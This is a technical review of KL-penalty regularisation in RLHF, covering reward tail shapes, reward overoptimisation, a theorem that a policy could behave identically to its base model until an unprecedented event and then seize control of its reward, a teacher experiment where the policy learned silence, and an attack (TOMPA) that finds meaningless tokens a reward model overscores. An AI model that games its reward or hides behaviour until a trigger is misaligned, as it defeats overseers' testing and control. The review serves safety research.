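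The Bayesian and adversarial readings lead to opposite policies when the reward for a response is uncertain. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) replace the single score r with a probability distribution, perhaps from several reward models, and ask what score training should use. Bayesian updating gives β · log E[exp(r/β)], which is at least the mean. Protection against an adversary gives −β · log E[exp(−r/β)], which is at most the mean. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the two scores are μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). At β = 0.05, a response with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score 3.5 on the Bayesian reading and −1.5 on the adversarial one.

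Hahami and colleagues favour the pessimistic score as a defence against reward hacking. But standard KL-regularised training cannot use this score, because an ordinary reward model outputs one number with no measure of uncertainty. They add that calculating the pessimistic score becomes unstable if the distribution of possible scores is itself heavy-tailed.

### Independent errors

Kwa and colleagues, the penalty's best-known critics, also proved the most optimistic result about it. Their Theorem 4 concerns a proxy reward U = V + X, where utility V and error X are light-tailed and V has no upper limit. As β falls towards zero, the optimal policy's average true utility goes to infinity. The result also requires error and utility to be independent under the base policy, a condition that appears in their discussion but not in the printed theorem.

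Since U = V + X, the tilt factors as exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the base policy, they remain independent under the tilted distribution, with V reweighted by exp(V/β) alone and X by exp(X/β) alone. Utility therefore has the same distribution as it would if the reward had no error.

It remains to show that the average of V grows without limit. The tilted distribution of V is the optimum for V itself under the same penalty, so its average is at least as high as the penalised score of any alternative. One alternative is to keep only the trajectories with utility of at least v. Their average utility is at least v, and their divergence is log[1/P(V ≥ v)]. Hence

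E[V] under π\* ≥ v − β · log[1/P(V ≥ v)].

As β goes to zero, the subtracted term vanishes, and v can be as large as we like. The error also grows and may account for most of the proxy reward, but it does not reduce utility.

The argument requires exp(U/β) to have a finite mean for every β, however small. Normal and exponential distributions are both light-tailed by Kwa and colleagues' definition, but only normal distributions meet this condition. If utility V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is an independent exponential with mean 1, then at β = 1.1 the tilt raises the average error from 1 to 11 but average utility only from 0 to 0.91. As β falls towards 1, the average error goes to infinity while average utility approaches 1. At or below 1, the tilt does not exist, so the theorem needs tails lighter than every exponential.

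Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for the other kind of optimisation they studied, which keeps only trajectories above a high score. Their Theorem 6 shows that average utility again grows without limit if error and utility are independent, utility is unbounded with a finite mean, and the error's tail drops fast enough for P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) to go to zero. *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives a rate for a related case, in which a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, the score adds normal error with standard deviation σ, and one selects the best-scoring of N answers. The chance of selecting a wrong answer then falls slowly to zero, roughly as exp(−√(2 · log N)/σ).

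Independence is the doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice, and they give a counterexample to a natural way of weakening it. Let V, the utility, be standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, let the error be normal with mean zero and variance 4; otherwise let it be zero. The proxy reward is unbiased, since the error averages zero at every level of utility, and the error has a light tail. Yet a very high score almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because a response without error would need extraordinary utility to reach the same score. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore never raises average utility above 1. (Kwa and colleagues print the limit as 0, but it is 1, since the utilities of the highest-scoring responses concentrate near the top of the range from −1 to 1.) If the same normal error applied at every level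 of utility, responses scoring 100 would have an average utility of 20.

In this counterexample, utility levels off, which is much milder than the failure under heavy tails. But a developer could check that a reward model is unbiased, find that its errors have light tails, and still get almost nothing from further optimisation.

### Measured tails

To find out which case applies to existing reward models, Kwa and colleagues tested two open models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The two were Starling 7B-alpha and a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. The researchers used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored those with Starling.

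They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard tool for detecting power-law tails. The estimator takes the k highest scores, divides each by the lowest of them, and averages the logarithms of the results. If the tail falls as a power of the score, the estimate stays near one over the exponent across a range of k. If the estimate never settles, the sample provides no evidence of a power law.

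Most of the evidence pointed to light tails. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts, for which the Hill estimate did not settle. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, one outlier stood apart from the exponential fit, and the Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of the range but fluctuated elsewhere. A stable value of 0.20 would ordinarily indicate a heavy tail that falls as the inverse fifth power of the score. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the result on Llama's texts, since no developer would use a random-token generator as the base policy. This seems right, because the theorems concern only the tail under the base policy.

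Random sampling provides little evidence about very rare trajectories. If something never happens in 16,000 samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 1 in 5,300. A trajectory that the base policy takes once in a billion times would almost certainly not appear. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method used to find text that defeats a model's safety training. It uses the reward model's gradients to choose promising token substitutions. They ran it on Starling for 1,000 iterations with sequences of 133 tokens.

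The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of about −0.33 for Llama's own texts, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise copied Llama, would have a divergence of

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. (The paper prints a minus sign before 1,339.7, which does not fit its own result of 13.35.) The same divergence would be enough for a policy to write only responses from the best 1 in 630,000 that Llama produces.

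A policy would gain from using the sequence only if the extra reward exceeded β times (1,339.7 + log 0.01). At β = 0.05, the sequence would have to score about 67 points above the average. The sequence that the search found scored 2.6 points above the average, so the penalty would have far outweighed the extra reward.

However, the search favoured the penalty because it looked for high reward without regard to how likely Llama was to write the text. The text it found has a log-probability of about −10 nats per token, close to the figure for picking tokens at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. A fluent sequence with the same reward might have a total log-probability of −200, which would lower the break-even point to about 10. Kwa and colleagues accept that a stronger search could find rewards high enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart, since theirs covered a tiny part of the possible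 sequences.

More recent measurements, though limited, agree with theirs. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, wanted to use a small sample to predict the best score among many responses, which requires a model of the tail. They took partial solutions that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had written to a competition mathematics problem, sampled 5,000 completions of each, and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. They show two such examples, both from this one small model. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also reports support for modelling reward distributions with normal components. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* observes that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like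 those they were trained on, so its first set of alignment experiments had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined how reliable such estimates are, using toxicity scores for text from four language models rather than reward-model scores. Zhou estimated the tail index, which is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential-type tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the index was 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it, so nearly all of the apparent effect had been sampling error.

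The scale of the scores mattered even more. The toxicity classifier outputs probabilities between 0 and 1, and on that scale Zhou's estimates ran from 0.9 to 1.2. Such values would normally indicate very heavy tails, which a bounded quantity cannot have. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and looked at the top 1% of scores, the estimates lay between −0.18 and 0, and the fit was much better. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not run comparable checks on whether a fitted tail model was stable. Their Hill estimates also depend on the zero point of the learned reward, which is arbitrary, because the estimator uses ratios of scores and adding a constant to every reward changes the result.

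An index of zero would not prove that rewards are light-tailed either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the standard classification behind the index, which sorts distributions by how the maximum of a large sample behaves. Normal and exponential tails have index zero, but so does the tail e^(−√t), which is heavy by the definition that matters for the KL penalty. The measurements are therefore good evidence against strong power laws in the range that samples can reach, but much weaker evidence that rewards are light-tailed in the sense that the defence of the penalty requires.

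### Overoptimisation without heavy tails

The light tails also leave an older finding unexplained. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against a proxy reward model and judged the results with a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for true utility. As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score lagged behind it and began to fall once the policy had diverged too far from the base policy. If errors were light-tailed enough and independent of utility, Theorem 4 would rule out such a decline at the exact optimum.

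Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and utility is the most likely explanation. A policy that favours outputs with large errors may also produce more of the features that people dislike but the proxy rewards. Alternatively, they say, a better search might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

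Average utility can fall even with light tails if error and utility are dependent. If utility V and error X are jointly normal, the tilt changes average utility by [Var(V) + Cov(V, X)]/β, which is negative when responses with large errors tend to be bad enough. In this model, average utility either rises steadily or falls steadily as the penalty weakens. For it to rise and then fall, the relation between error and utility has to be worse among high-scoring responses than among ordinary ones.

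Gao and colleagues' curves are partly reassuring about hidden behaviour. The decline they show comes with a growing divergence, so a developer who monitors the divergence and tests the outputs has some warning. The policies in Theorem 1 would lie at the opposite end of such a graph, with a huge proxy reward and a divergence close to zero. But the curves also weaken any claim that light tails make the penalty enough. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

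### Which rewards are bounded

All the measurements above concern learned scores. Developers also train on automatic checks and, potentially, on outcomes such as profit, and these rewards have very different tails.

A pass/fail check is the safest case because it cannot give a policy a large gain for behaviour that almost never occurs. If the reward is either 0 or 1, changing one output in 10,000 can raise the average by at most 0.0001. To raise the pass rate by ten percentage points, a policy must change at least a tenth of its outputs.

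With a pass/fail reward, the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β) and leaves the proportions among passing responses unchanged. At β = 0.05, a base policy that passes once in a million attempts becomes one that passes 99.8% of the time. If one in a thousand of the base policy's passing programs cheats the tests, the same fraction of the optimal policy's passing programs will cheat. If the only way to pass is to cheat, the optimal policy will cheat nearly always, which a reviewer would soon notice. A bounded reward does not limit how much damage a passing response can do, but training with it does not favour damaging responses over others that pass.

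A learned score has no natural limit of this kind. In the usual design, which Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of the features in a transformer's final representation of the text. Many transformers normalise that representation, which caps the score, but the cap can be far above any score in the training data. Human comparisons do little to correct scores that high. Under the standard model for fitting scores to comparisons, a response that scores 10 points above another should win 99.995% of the time, and one that scores 1,000 points above it should win practically every time. Whether a strange input scores 10 or 1,000 therefore depends mostly on how the network generalises.

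Heavy tails are most likely when the reward measures profit or another open-ended outcome. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with 10,000 from a heavy-tailed Lomax distribution, a relative of the Pareto. The normal sample had a range of less than 10, while the Lomax sample included a few values around 400.

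With profit, though, an extreme reward need not be an error. The money from a hugely profitable trade is real, so utility may be as heavy-tailed as the proxy, and Corollary 1 no longer applies. As with the lottery, the agent also cannot simply choose to win. The danger is greater when the agent can directly influence an open-ended measure, such as an account balance in a simulator with a bug. A fixed sequence of actions can then raise the score with no practical limit and without any real gain.

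## The argument that the base policy is the weak point

A KL penalty can also fail when every reward lies between 0 and 1, because the base policy may be a poor guide to what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* about base policies that learn by imitation, such as language models trained to predict human text. Developers may trust the people who wrote the text to avoid certain terrible actions, and would like the trained policy to stay close to those people, but the penalty keeps it close to the imitation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) make the same claims in the abstract of the conference version, which has the same title.

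### Close to the imitation, far from the original

We call the people's behaviour the trusted policy. Even if the base policy is close to the trusted policy in KL divergence, and the trained policy is close to the base policy, the trained policy can be far from the trusted one. Ordinary distances rule this out, since two towns that each lie within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. KL divergence has no such rule, as Cohen and colleagues prove in two lines.

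Suppose that the trusted policy never presses a certain button, that the base policy presses it 0.5% of the time, and that the trained policy copies the base policy exactly. Then

KL(trusted‖base) = log(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005,

KL(trained‖base) = 0,

KL(trained‖trusted) = ∞.

The last divergence is infinite because the trained policy sometimes takes an action that the trusted policy never takes. If the base policy pressed the button less often, the first divergence would shrink towards zero, but the last would stay infinite.

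Training a model to predict human text reduces KL(trusted‖base). Because KL divergence is asymmetric, this quantity hardly rises when the model assigns a little probability to things that people never do. Suppose people would take some action once in a trillion times, and the base policy, because of its uncertainty, gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The base policy is still an excellent imitation, with a divergence of about 0.001 nats. But a trained policy that always took the action would be only 6.9 nats from the base policy, compared with 27.6 nats from the human policy.

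An imitator is most likely to make such overestimates in unfamiliar situations. If it has never seen how people act in a situation, it ought to spread its predictions widely, so it will give some probability to many actions that people would never take. Reinforcement learning can then pick whichever of these actions earns the most reward.

### Waiting for an unprecedented event

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows how little even an ideal imitator can rule out. (It is unrelated to Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 1.) The theorem considers one long lifetime of actions and observations, in which trusted people choose the actions up to some point and the trained policy chooses the rest.

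The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction over every computer program that might be generating the actions. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As the imitator observes more actions, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them well. Its prediction is the weighted average of theirs.

Take any of these programs and add an instruction: once an event E has happened, search for actions that earn nearly the maximum reward, and take them. Until then, run the original program. If the addition takes Δ bits, the modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. While E has not happened, the two programs make identical predictions, so no quantity of data can change the ratio of their weights. Since every program has a modified version of this kind, the modified programs together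 hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E first occurs. From then on, they all predict reward-maximising actions. For every sequence of later actions a, therefore,

base(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · maximiser(a),

where the maximiser is the policy that the added instruction describes. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities never exceeds Δ · log 2, so the KL divergence can't exceed it either. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound than the proof supports.)

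If the addition takes 100 bits, the divergence over everything the policy does after E is at most 69 nats. Ziegler and colleagues' target of a third of a nat per token would allow that much in about 200 tokens. Over a million tokens, 69 nats is 0.00007 nats per token.

The trained policy can match the base policy exactly until E occurs. By the chain rule, the lifetime divergence is the divergence before E plus the expected divergence after it, so such a policy still has its whole divergence allowance when E occurs. Until then, no test of its outputs could distinguish it from the base policy. Unlike rare extreme trajectories that occur at a steady rate, the switch in behaviour will not appear in any number of trials without E. An evaluator who can bring about E will probably see the switch quickly.

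This also explains why the argument needs no heavy tail. The KL penalty for switching applies once, but the policy can collect reward for the rest of its lifetime. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 69 nats subtracts about 3.5 points of reward, which an extra 0.01 points per step would offset in 350 steps. Under a cap well below 69 nats, the policy could still switch some of the time. If the base policy gives the switch a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a cap of 10 nats allows the trained policy to switch in about 15% of lifetimes.

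### What the switch costs to describe

Δ depends on the length of the shortest program that specifies the event, the utility function and a target for the search, plus a small constant for the search code. A utility function that adds up rewards takes very little code. Even if the plan that earns the reward is elaborate, the program only has to contain the instruction to search for it.

The target is harder to understand than the other two terms, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The search needs the product of the target reward and the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. One can choose the target so that this product has a short description, perhaps by giving up some reward.

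More training data affects the bound only by ruling out simple events as candidates for E, which must not have happened before. The remaining candidates take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in someone's second month of life with the simplest in their most recent month. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity (Proposition 2).

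Their proof uses the step count because reaching step T is always unprecedented and some large numbers have very short descriptions. After a million steps, the policy could wait for step 2²⁰, and after a trillion it could wait for step 2⁴⁰. Writing 40 instead of 20 takes about one more bit, which adds 0.7 nats to the bound, so a million times as much experience hardly raises the bound for the switch. The proposition places no limit on how long the policy may have to wait, but in both examples the wait is less than 10% of the steps already taken.

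The theorem shows that a policy with a bounded KL divergence can earn nearly the maximum reward, as the imitator predicts it. Whether that is dangerous depends on which strategies can earn that much. Cohen and colleagues suppose that the only ones that come close are unsafe strategies in which the system permanently secures maximal reward by thwarting human control and setting its own reward. If a harmless strategy did equally well, the theorem would give no reason to expect harm.

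### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model not fine-tuned for chat, which also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and that rating was the policy's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

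The researchers had trouble tuning a fixed KL penalty, so they built a cap on KL divergence from the base policy into the policy itself. The cap was a total of 10 or 20 nats per episode, which the policy could use at any point in the episode. They raised the cap gradually from zero over the first half of training. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

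With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty replies take few tokens, so many fit into an episode, and the policy switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used much of its KL budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, the base model, Mixtral, also gave more of them a high probability, so continuing the pattern added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the policy to change the spacing or ensure that replies were empty, but it used almost all of the budget to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

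The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy against 10 nats | base, 84.7% | base, 71.0% |
| Base policy against 20 nats | base, 88.7% | base, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

They also retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the divergence per token, empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because a larger share of the conversation came after the change. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a policy by its total divergence, not its divergence per token.

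These results support the claim that a modest KL budget can allow a lasting change of behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about hidden behaviour. The silence was frequent, and a developer who read a few transcripts would have noticed it. It also didn't depend on an unprecedented event or any other trigger. Silence was a simple behaviour, but not because it maximised reward, so, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't confirm the step in their argument from near-maximal reward to a short description.

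It is also uncertain how far the policy had moved from the people Mixtral imitates. A distance of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that occurs in one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data repeatedly give no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" even that often, so they guess that the policy was more than 10 nats from the real source of the text. That is plausible, but they did not measure it, and web text may include damaged transcripts with many blank turns.

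They also offer their argument as an explanation for the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. A policy that amplifies simple behaviours the imitator could not rule out might well produce such a fall, even without heavy-tailed errors. The teacher experiment supports this explanation only loosely, because it had no gold score to compare with Gao and colleagues' curves.

### An imitator that asks for help

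Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy while keeping KL divergence. They prove that a limit on total variation distance would work worse. Their new base policy is an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) that gives each action a deliberately low probability and, with the remaining probability, asks a person for help.

The imitator keeps a set of leading models of the person it imitates. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models at least as probable as it, itself included. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. The rest of the time, it asks for help, so it never asks when the models agree. Suppose the set contains two models, one giving actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other giving them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes A with probability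 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time.

The guarantee follows if the true model of the person is in the set. The imitator's probability for any action is then no higher than the person's own, so a policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. Every policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never take some action, the imitator assigns it probability zero, and no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can take it. The modified programs in Theorem 1 can no longer help the trained policy, even if they're in the set, because the imitator's probability for an action can't exceed the true model's.

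If α is less than δ times the true model's initial weight, the true model stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires the true model to be among the candidates from the start. The developer also has to estimate its initial weight, which nobody would know in advance.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem with about half a million candidate models. It imitated a travel agency employee who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom would leave once the choices clearly failed to match their tastes. No client left in any of 20 runs. They also prove that requests for help become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite expected sum. An imitator whose request probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps would meet this condition and still ask about 2,000 times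 in the first million steps.

Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for language. It would have to track a vast number of models and identify which ones are still worth considering. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for those models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. Agreement among the networks gives no protection if they all make the same mistake.

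### Objections to the ideal imitator

A more basic obstacle may be how often the imitator has to ask for help. A reader commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 forum post that presented the imitator, described a case with N candidate models, one of them correct, in which some wrong model disagrees with the correct one at every decision. The imitator would then have to ask for help N times. More generally, the number of requests could grow in proportion to one over the true model's initial weight, which the reader thought was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a model of a human.

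Cohen replied that the dependence could be no better than that and that "the bound I prove is worse", but found the case unrealistic because most wrong models would fail on ordinary data and drop out quickly. The long-run number of requests would then depend on the weight of treacherous models, which predict correctly until a chosen moment, relative to honest ones. Cohen expected the treacherous models to need longer descriptions, since they must compute both the truth and when to depart from it. The reader answered that if they needed 100 bits *fewer*, there would be around 2¹⁰⁰ of them ahead of the honest model. Neither convinced the other, and the proposal's practicality depends heavily on who is right.

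Another reader objected that trained networks are not Bayesian reasoners. This reader withdrew the charge that the proof had assumed the problem away, but still thought most of the danger came from how gradient descent differs from ideal Bayesian learning. The objection also applies to Theorem 1. Cohen and colleagues name the reliance on Solomonoff induction as the main limitation of their negative results, but argue that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us wary of systems that come closer to that ideal.

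The reply is weakest where computation matters. Solomonoff induction gives weight to short programs however long they take to run, including programs that search through every possible plan. A real network cannot run such a search while predicting the next token, so it may give the actions of an elaborate plan far less probability than the theorem requires. If so, the KL penalty would protect better than the theorem suggests. Staying silent in the teacher experiment needed no search, so the experiment doesn't show how much probability a real base policy gives to complicated reward-maximising behaviour.

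A base policy that rules out everything people would never do also rules out useful things they would never think of. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and expect their approach to allow decent superhuman performance, though not the best possible. Developers may find the limitation serious in fields where people can recognise a good result but could not have found the steps that lead to it.

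Even a perfect imitation would not prevent catastrophic Goodhart. The guarantee makes the trained policy's divergence from a trusted person no larger than its divergence from the imitator, but a small KL divergence still permits rare extreme trajectories if the person has any chance of taking them. Suppose the person would take such a trajectory once in 10 billion times, and the cautious imitator gives it a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ but otherwise agrees with the person. If the trained policy takes it once in 10,000 times, its divergence is about 0.0013 nats from the person and 0.0036 nats from the imitator. To rule the trajectory out, the imitator would have to give it a probability of exactly zero.

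## The argument for a different constraint

A rare extreme trajectory adds little to the KL penalty because the penalty averages the logarithm of a probability ratio. Some researchers would average the ratio itself, limit its largest value, or compare the situations a policy reaches instead of its individual actions. Others would change the reward or the training procedure. Each of these changes has drawbacks. In particular, a constraint based only on probabilities restricts improbable good ideas as much as equally improbable exploits.

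### Averaging the ratio itself

The chi-squared divergence is the average ratio minus one:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] − 1,

where the expectation is over the trained policy's trajectories. If the trained policy raises the probability of an extreme trajectory from q to a much larger p and otherwise copies the base policy, this comes to about p²/q. In the opening example, where p is 1/10,000 and q is one in a billion, it is 10. If the base policy took the trajectory once in 10¹⁰⁰ responses, the chi-squared divergence would be 10⁹², while the KL divergence would be only 0.022 nats.

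The table compares several measures for the three policies in the earlier Pareto example, each of which raises the average reward by 20.

| Threshold t | KL (nats) | Total variation | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 1.5 (nats) | Rényi, order 3 (nats) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.19 | 9.2 | 1,000,000 |
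| 10,000,000 | 0.000017 | 0.000001 | 100 | 0.020 | 11.5 | 100,000,000 |

The chi-squared divergence is the same in every row, so making exploits rarer and more extreme no longer lowers the penalty. The penalty still does not rule these policies out, since at β = 0.05 it subtracts only 5 from a gain of 20. But for policies of this form, the gain minus the penalty cannot exceed 1/β, which is 20 here, whereas with KL it has no limit.

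If the reward has a finite standard deviation σ under the base policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a general bound:

E[U] under π − E[U] under π₀ ≤ σ · √χ².

The Pareto reward in the table has an exponent of 2, which is just low enough to make its variance infinite. With exponent 3, σ would be 0.87, and a chi-squared cap of 100 would limit the gain to 8.7. With exponent 1.5, the variance would also be infinite, and the chi-squared divergence of the same construction would fall to zero as t grows, just as KL does. With exponent 2, a fixed chi-squared cap still allows unlimited gains, but only if the policy spreads its extra probability over a vast range of scores. Under a cap of 1, a policy can gain about 5.3 by using scores up to ten million, and about 21 by using scores up to 10¹⁰⁰.

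A policy can still hide behaviour when its gain is bounded. In the opening example, the exact optimum under a chi-squared penalty takes the 200,000-point trajectory with probability of about Uq/(2β). This is 1 in 10,000 at β = 1, and it stays between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million for every β from 0.01 to 100. The KL optimum takes the trajectory either almost always or almost never, except in a narrow range of β. So in this example the chi-squared penalty greatly reduces the exploitation but also makes it harder to see.

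The chi-squared penalty also suppresses rare successes. On a pass/fail task that the base policy passes once in a million attempts, the KL optimum with β = 0.05 passes 99.8% of the time, while the chi-squared optimum with the same β passes about 11 times in a million. To raise the chi-squared optimum's pass rate to 50%, the developer would have to lower β to about 0.000001, and the penalty would then not protect against the 200,000-point trajectory.

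### Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, raises the ratio to a power before averaging:

D_α(π‖π₀) = log E[(π(τ)/π₀(τ))^(α−1)] / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), or about 4.6 nats in every row of the table. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio.

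Higher orders protect against heavier tails. For a Pareto reward with exponent a, the divergence of the rare-extreme policies grows with the threshold if a is above α/(α − 1) and vanishes if a is below it. Order 1.5 therefore works only for exponents above 3, which is why it fails in the table, while order 3 works for exponents above 1.5. An order-3 cap of 1 nat keeps the average reward in the Pareto example below 4.9, compared with 2 for the base policy, by Hölder's inequality (a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz).

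*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proposes a Rényi cap for language models and derives the best policy under it. Unless the cap is so loose that the policy can produce only top-scoring responses, the optimum multiplies each response's base probability by a power of its score above some threshold s,

(U − s)^(1/(α−1)),

and drops every response below s. If s is 0, a score of 200,000 gets 10,000 times the weight of a score of 20 at order 2, and only 100 times the weight at order 3. The exponential tilt would multiply their relative weight by exp(199,980/β). The derivation assumes that the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), which at order 2 means a finite variance.

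The paper's guarantee about average reward (Theorem 5.2) needs a stronger assumption. The reward's distance from its mean must be sub-Weibull, meaning it exceeds x with probability at most 2 · exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This family includes heavy tails such as e^(−√x), where θ is ½, but all its members have finite moments of every order, which no Pareto tail has. The theorem therefore does not cover the rewards in the table, even at orders where Hölder's inequality does.

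For rewards that do qualify, the gain in average reward is at most

C · (2^(1/θ) · [D_α(π‖π₀) + k]^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the reward's scale and k depends on α and θ. A KL cap gives no such bound when θ is below 1. The constants are very loose, however. At order 2 with θ = ½, the formula permits a gain of about 335 times C even when the divergence is zero and the two policies are identical. For the tail e^(−√x), whose standard deviation is 4.5, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits the gain to 5.9 at a divergence of 1 nat, while the theorem's limit is over 1,600. The theorem is useful at large divergences, because its bound grows as the square of the number of nats and the other grows exponentially.

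### Experiments with heavy-tailed rewards

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* also compares the two penalties in training. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. A smaller reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger one, which was not used in training, supplied the gold reward. The experimenters made the tail heavy by raising the absolute value of each rescaled score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which preserves the order of the responses. At the eighth power, a score of 4 becomes 65,536 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. A normally distributed score becomes sub-Weibull with θ = ¼, which the guarantee covers.

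They trained for up to 1,500 steps at each whole-number order from 1 (KL) to 10, testing the policy every ten steps on 128 held-out prompts. With heavy tails and a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 and above, the gold reward usually rose and then levelled off.

The comparison favours the higher orders because every run used β = 1. For any given policy, the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher-order runs had a stricter penalty. A KL run with a larger β might also have avoided the collapse. The paper repeats the test with heavy-tailed random noise added to the reward, but lists only orders 2 to 10 for it, so that test does not show whether they have an advantage over KL.

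Another experiment produced heavy tails by attacking a reward model. The attack, TOMPA, trains a language model to produce token numbers and feeds them directly to the reward model, without converting them to readable text. This lets the attacker find meaningless token patterns with abnormally high scores. The attacking model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the target was an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The experimenters trained on 5,000 prompts with eight attempts at each. They also decoded the outputs into text and scored it with an unrelated reward model, only for monitoring. Under KL, the target's scores developed a heavier upper tail and kept rising after the monitoring score had begun to fall. At orders 2 and 4, the tail was lighter and the two scores tended to rise together before levelling off.

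This is better evidence that heavy tails can arise without anyone adding them, but it concerns the rewards of trained attackers, while the theorems concern the tail under the base policy. In both experiments, the failure under KL regularisation showed up in average scores on ordinary evaluations. Neither experiment tested whether a Rényi penalty stops a policy from exploiting the reward once in 10,000 times.

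### Capping the largest ratio

The strictest version of the idea forbids the trained policy from taking any trajectory more than k times as often as the base policy does. With k = 100, anything the base policy does once in a billion times can happen at most once in ten million, however high its reward. The trained policy's average on any non-negative cost function is also at most k times the base policy's.

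The best policy under this cap is a quantilizer, which keeps the top 1/k of the base policy's behaviour, ranked by proxy reward, and samples from it in the original proportions. Cohen and colleagues cite Taylor's 2016 work on quantilization as closely related to KL regularisation.

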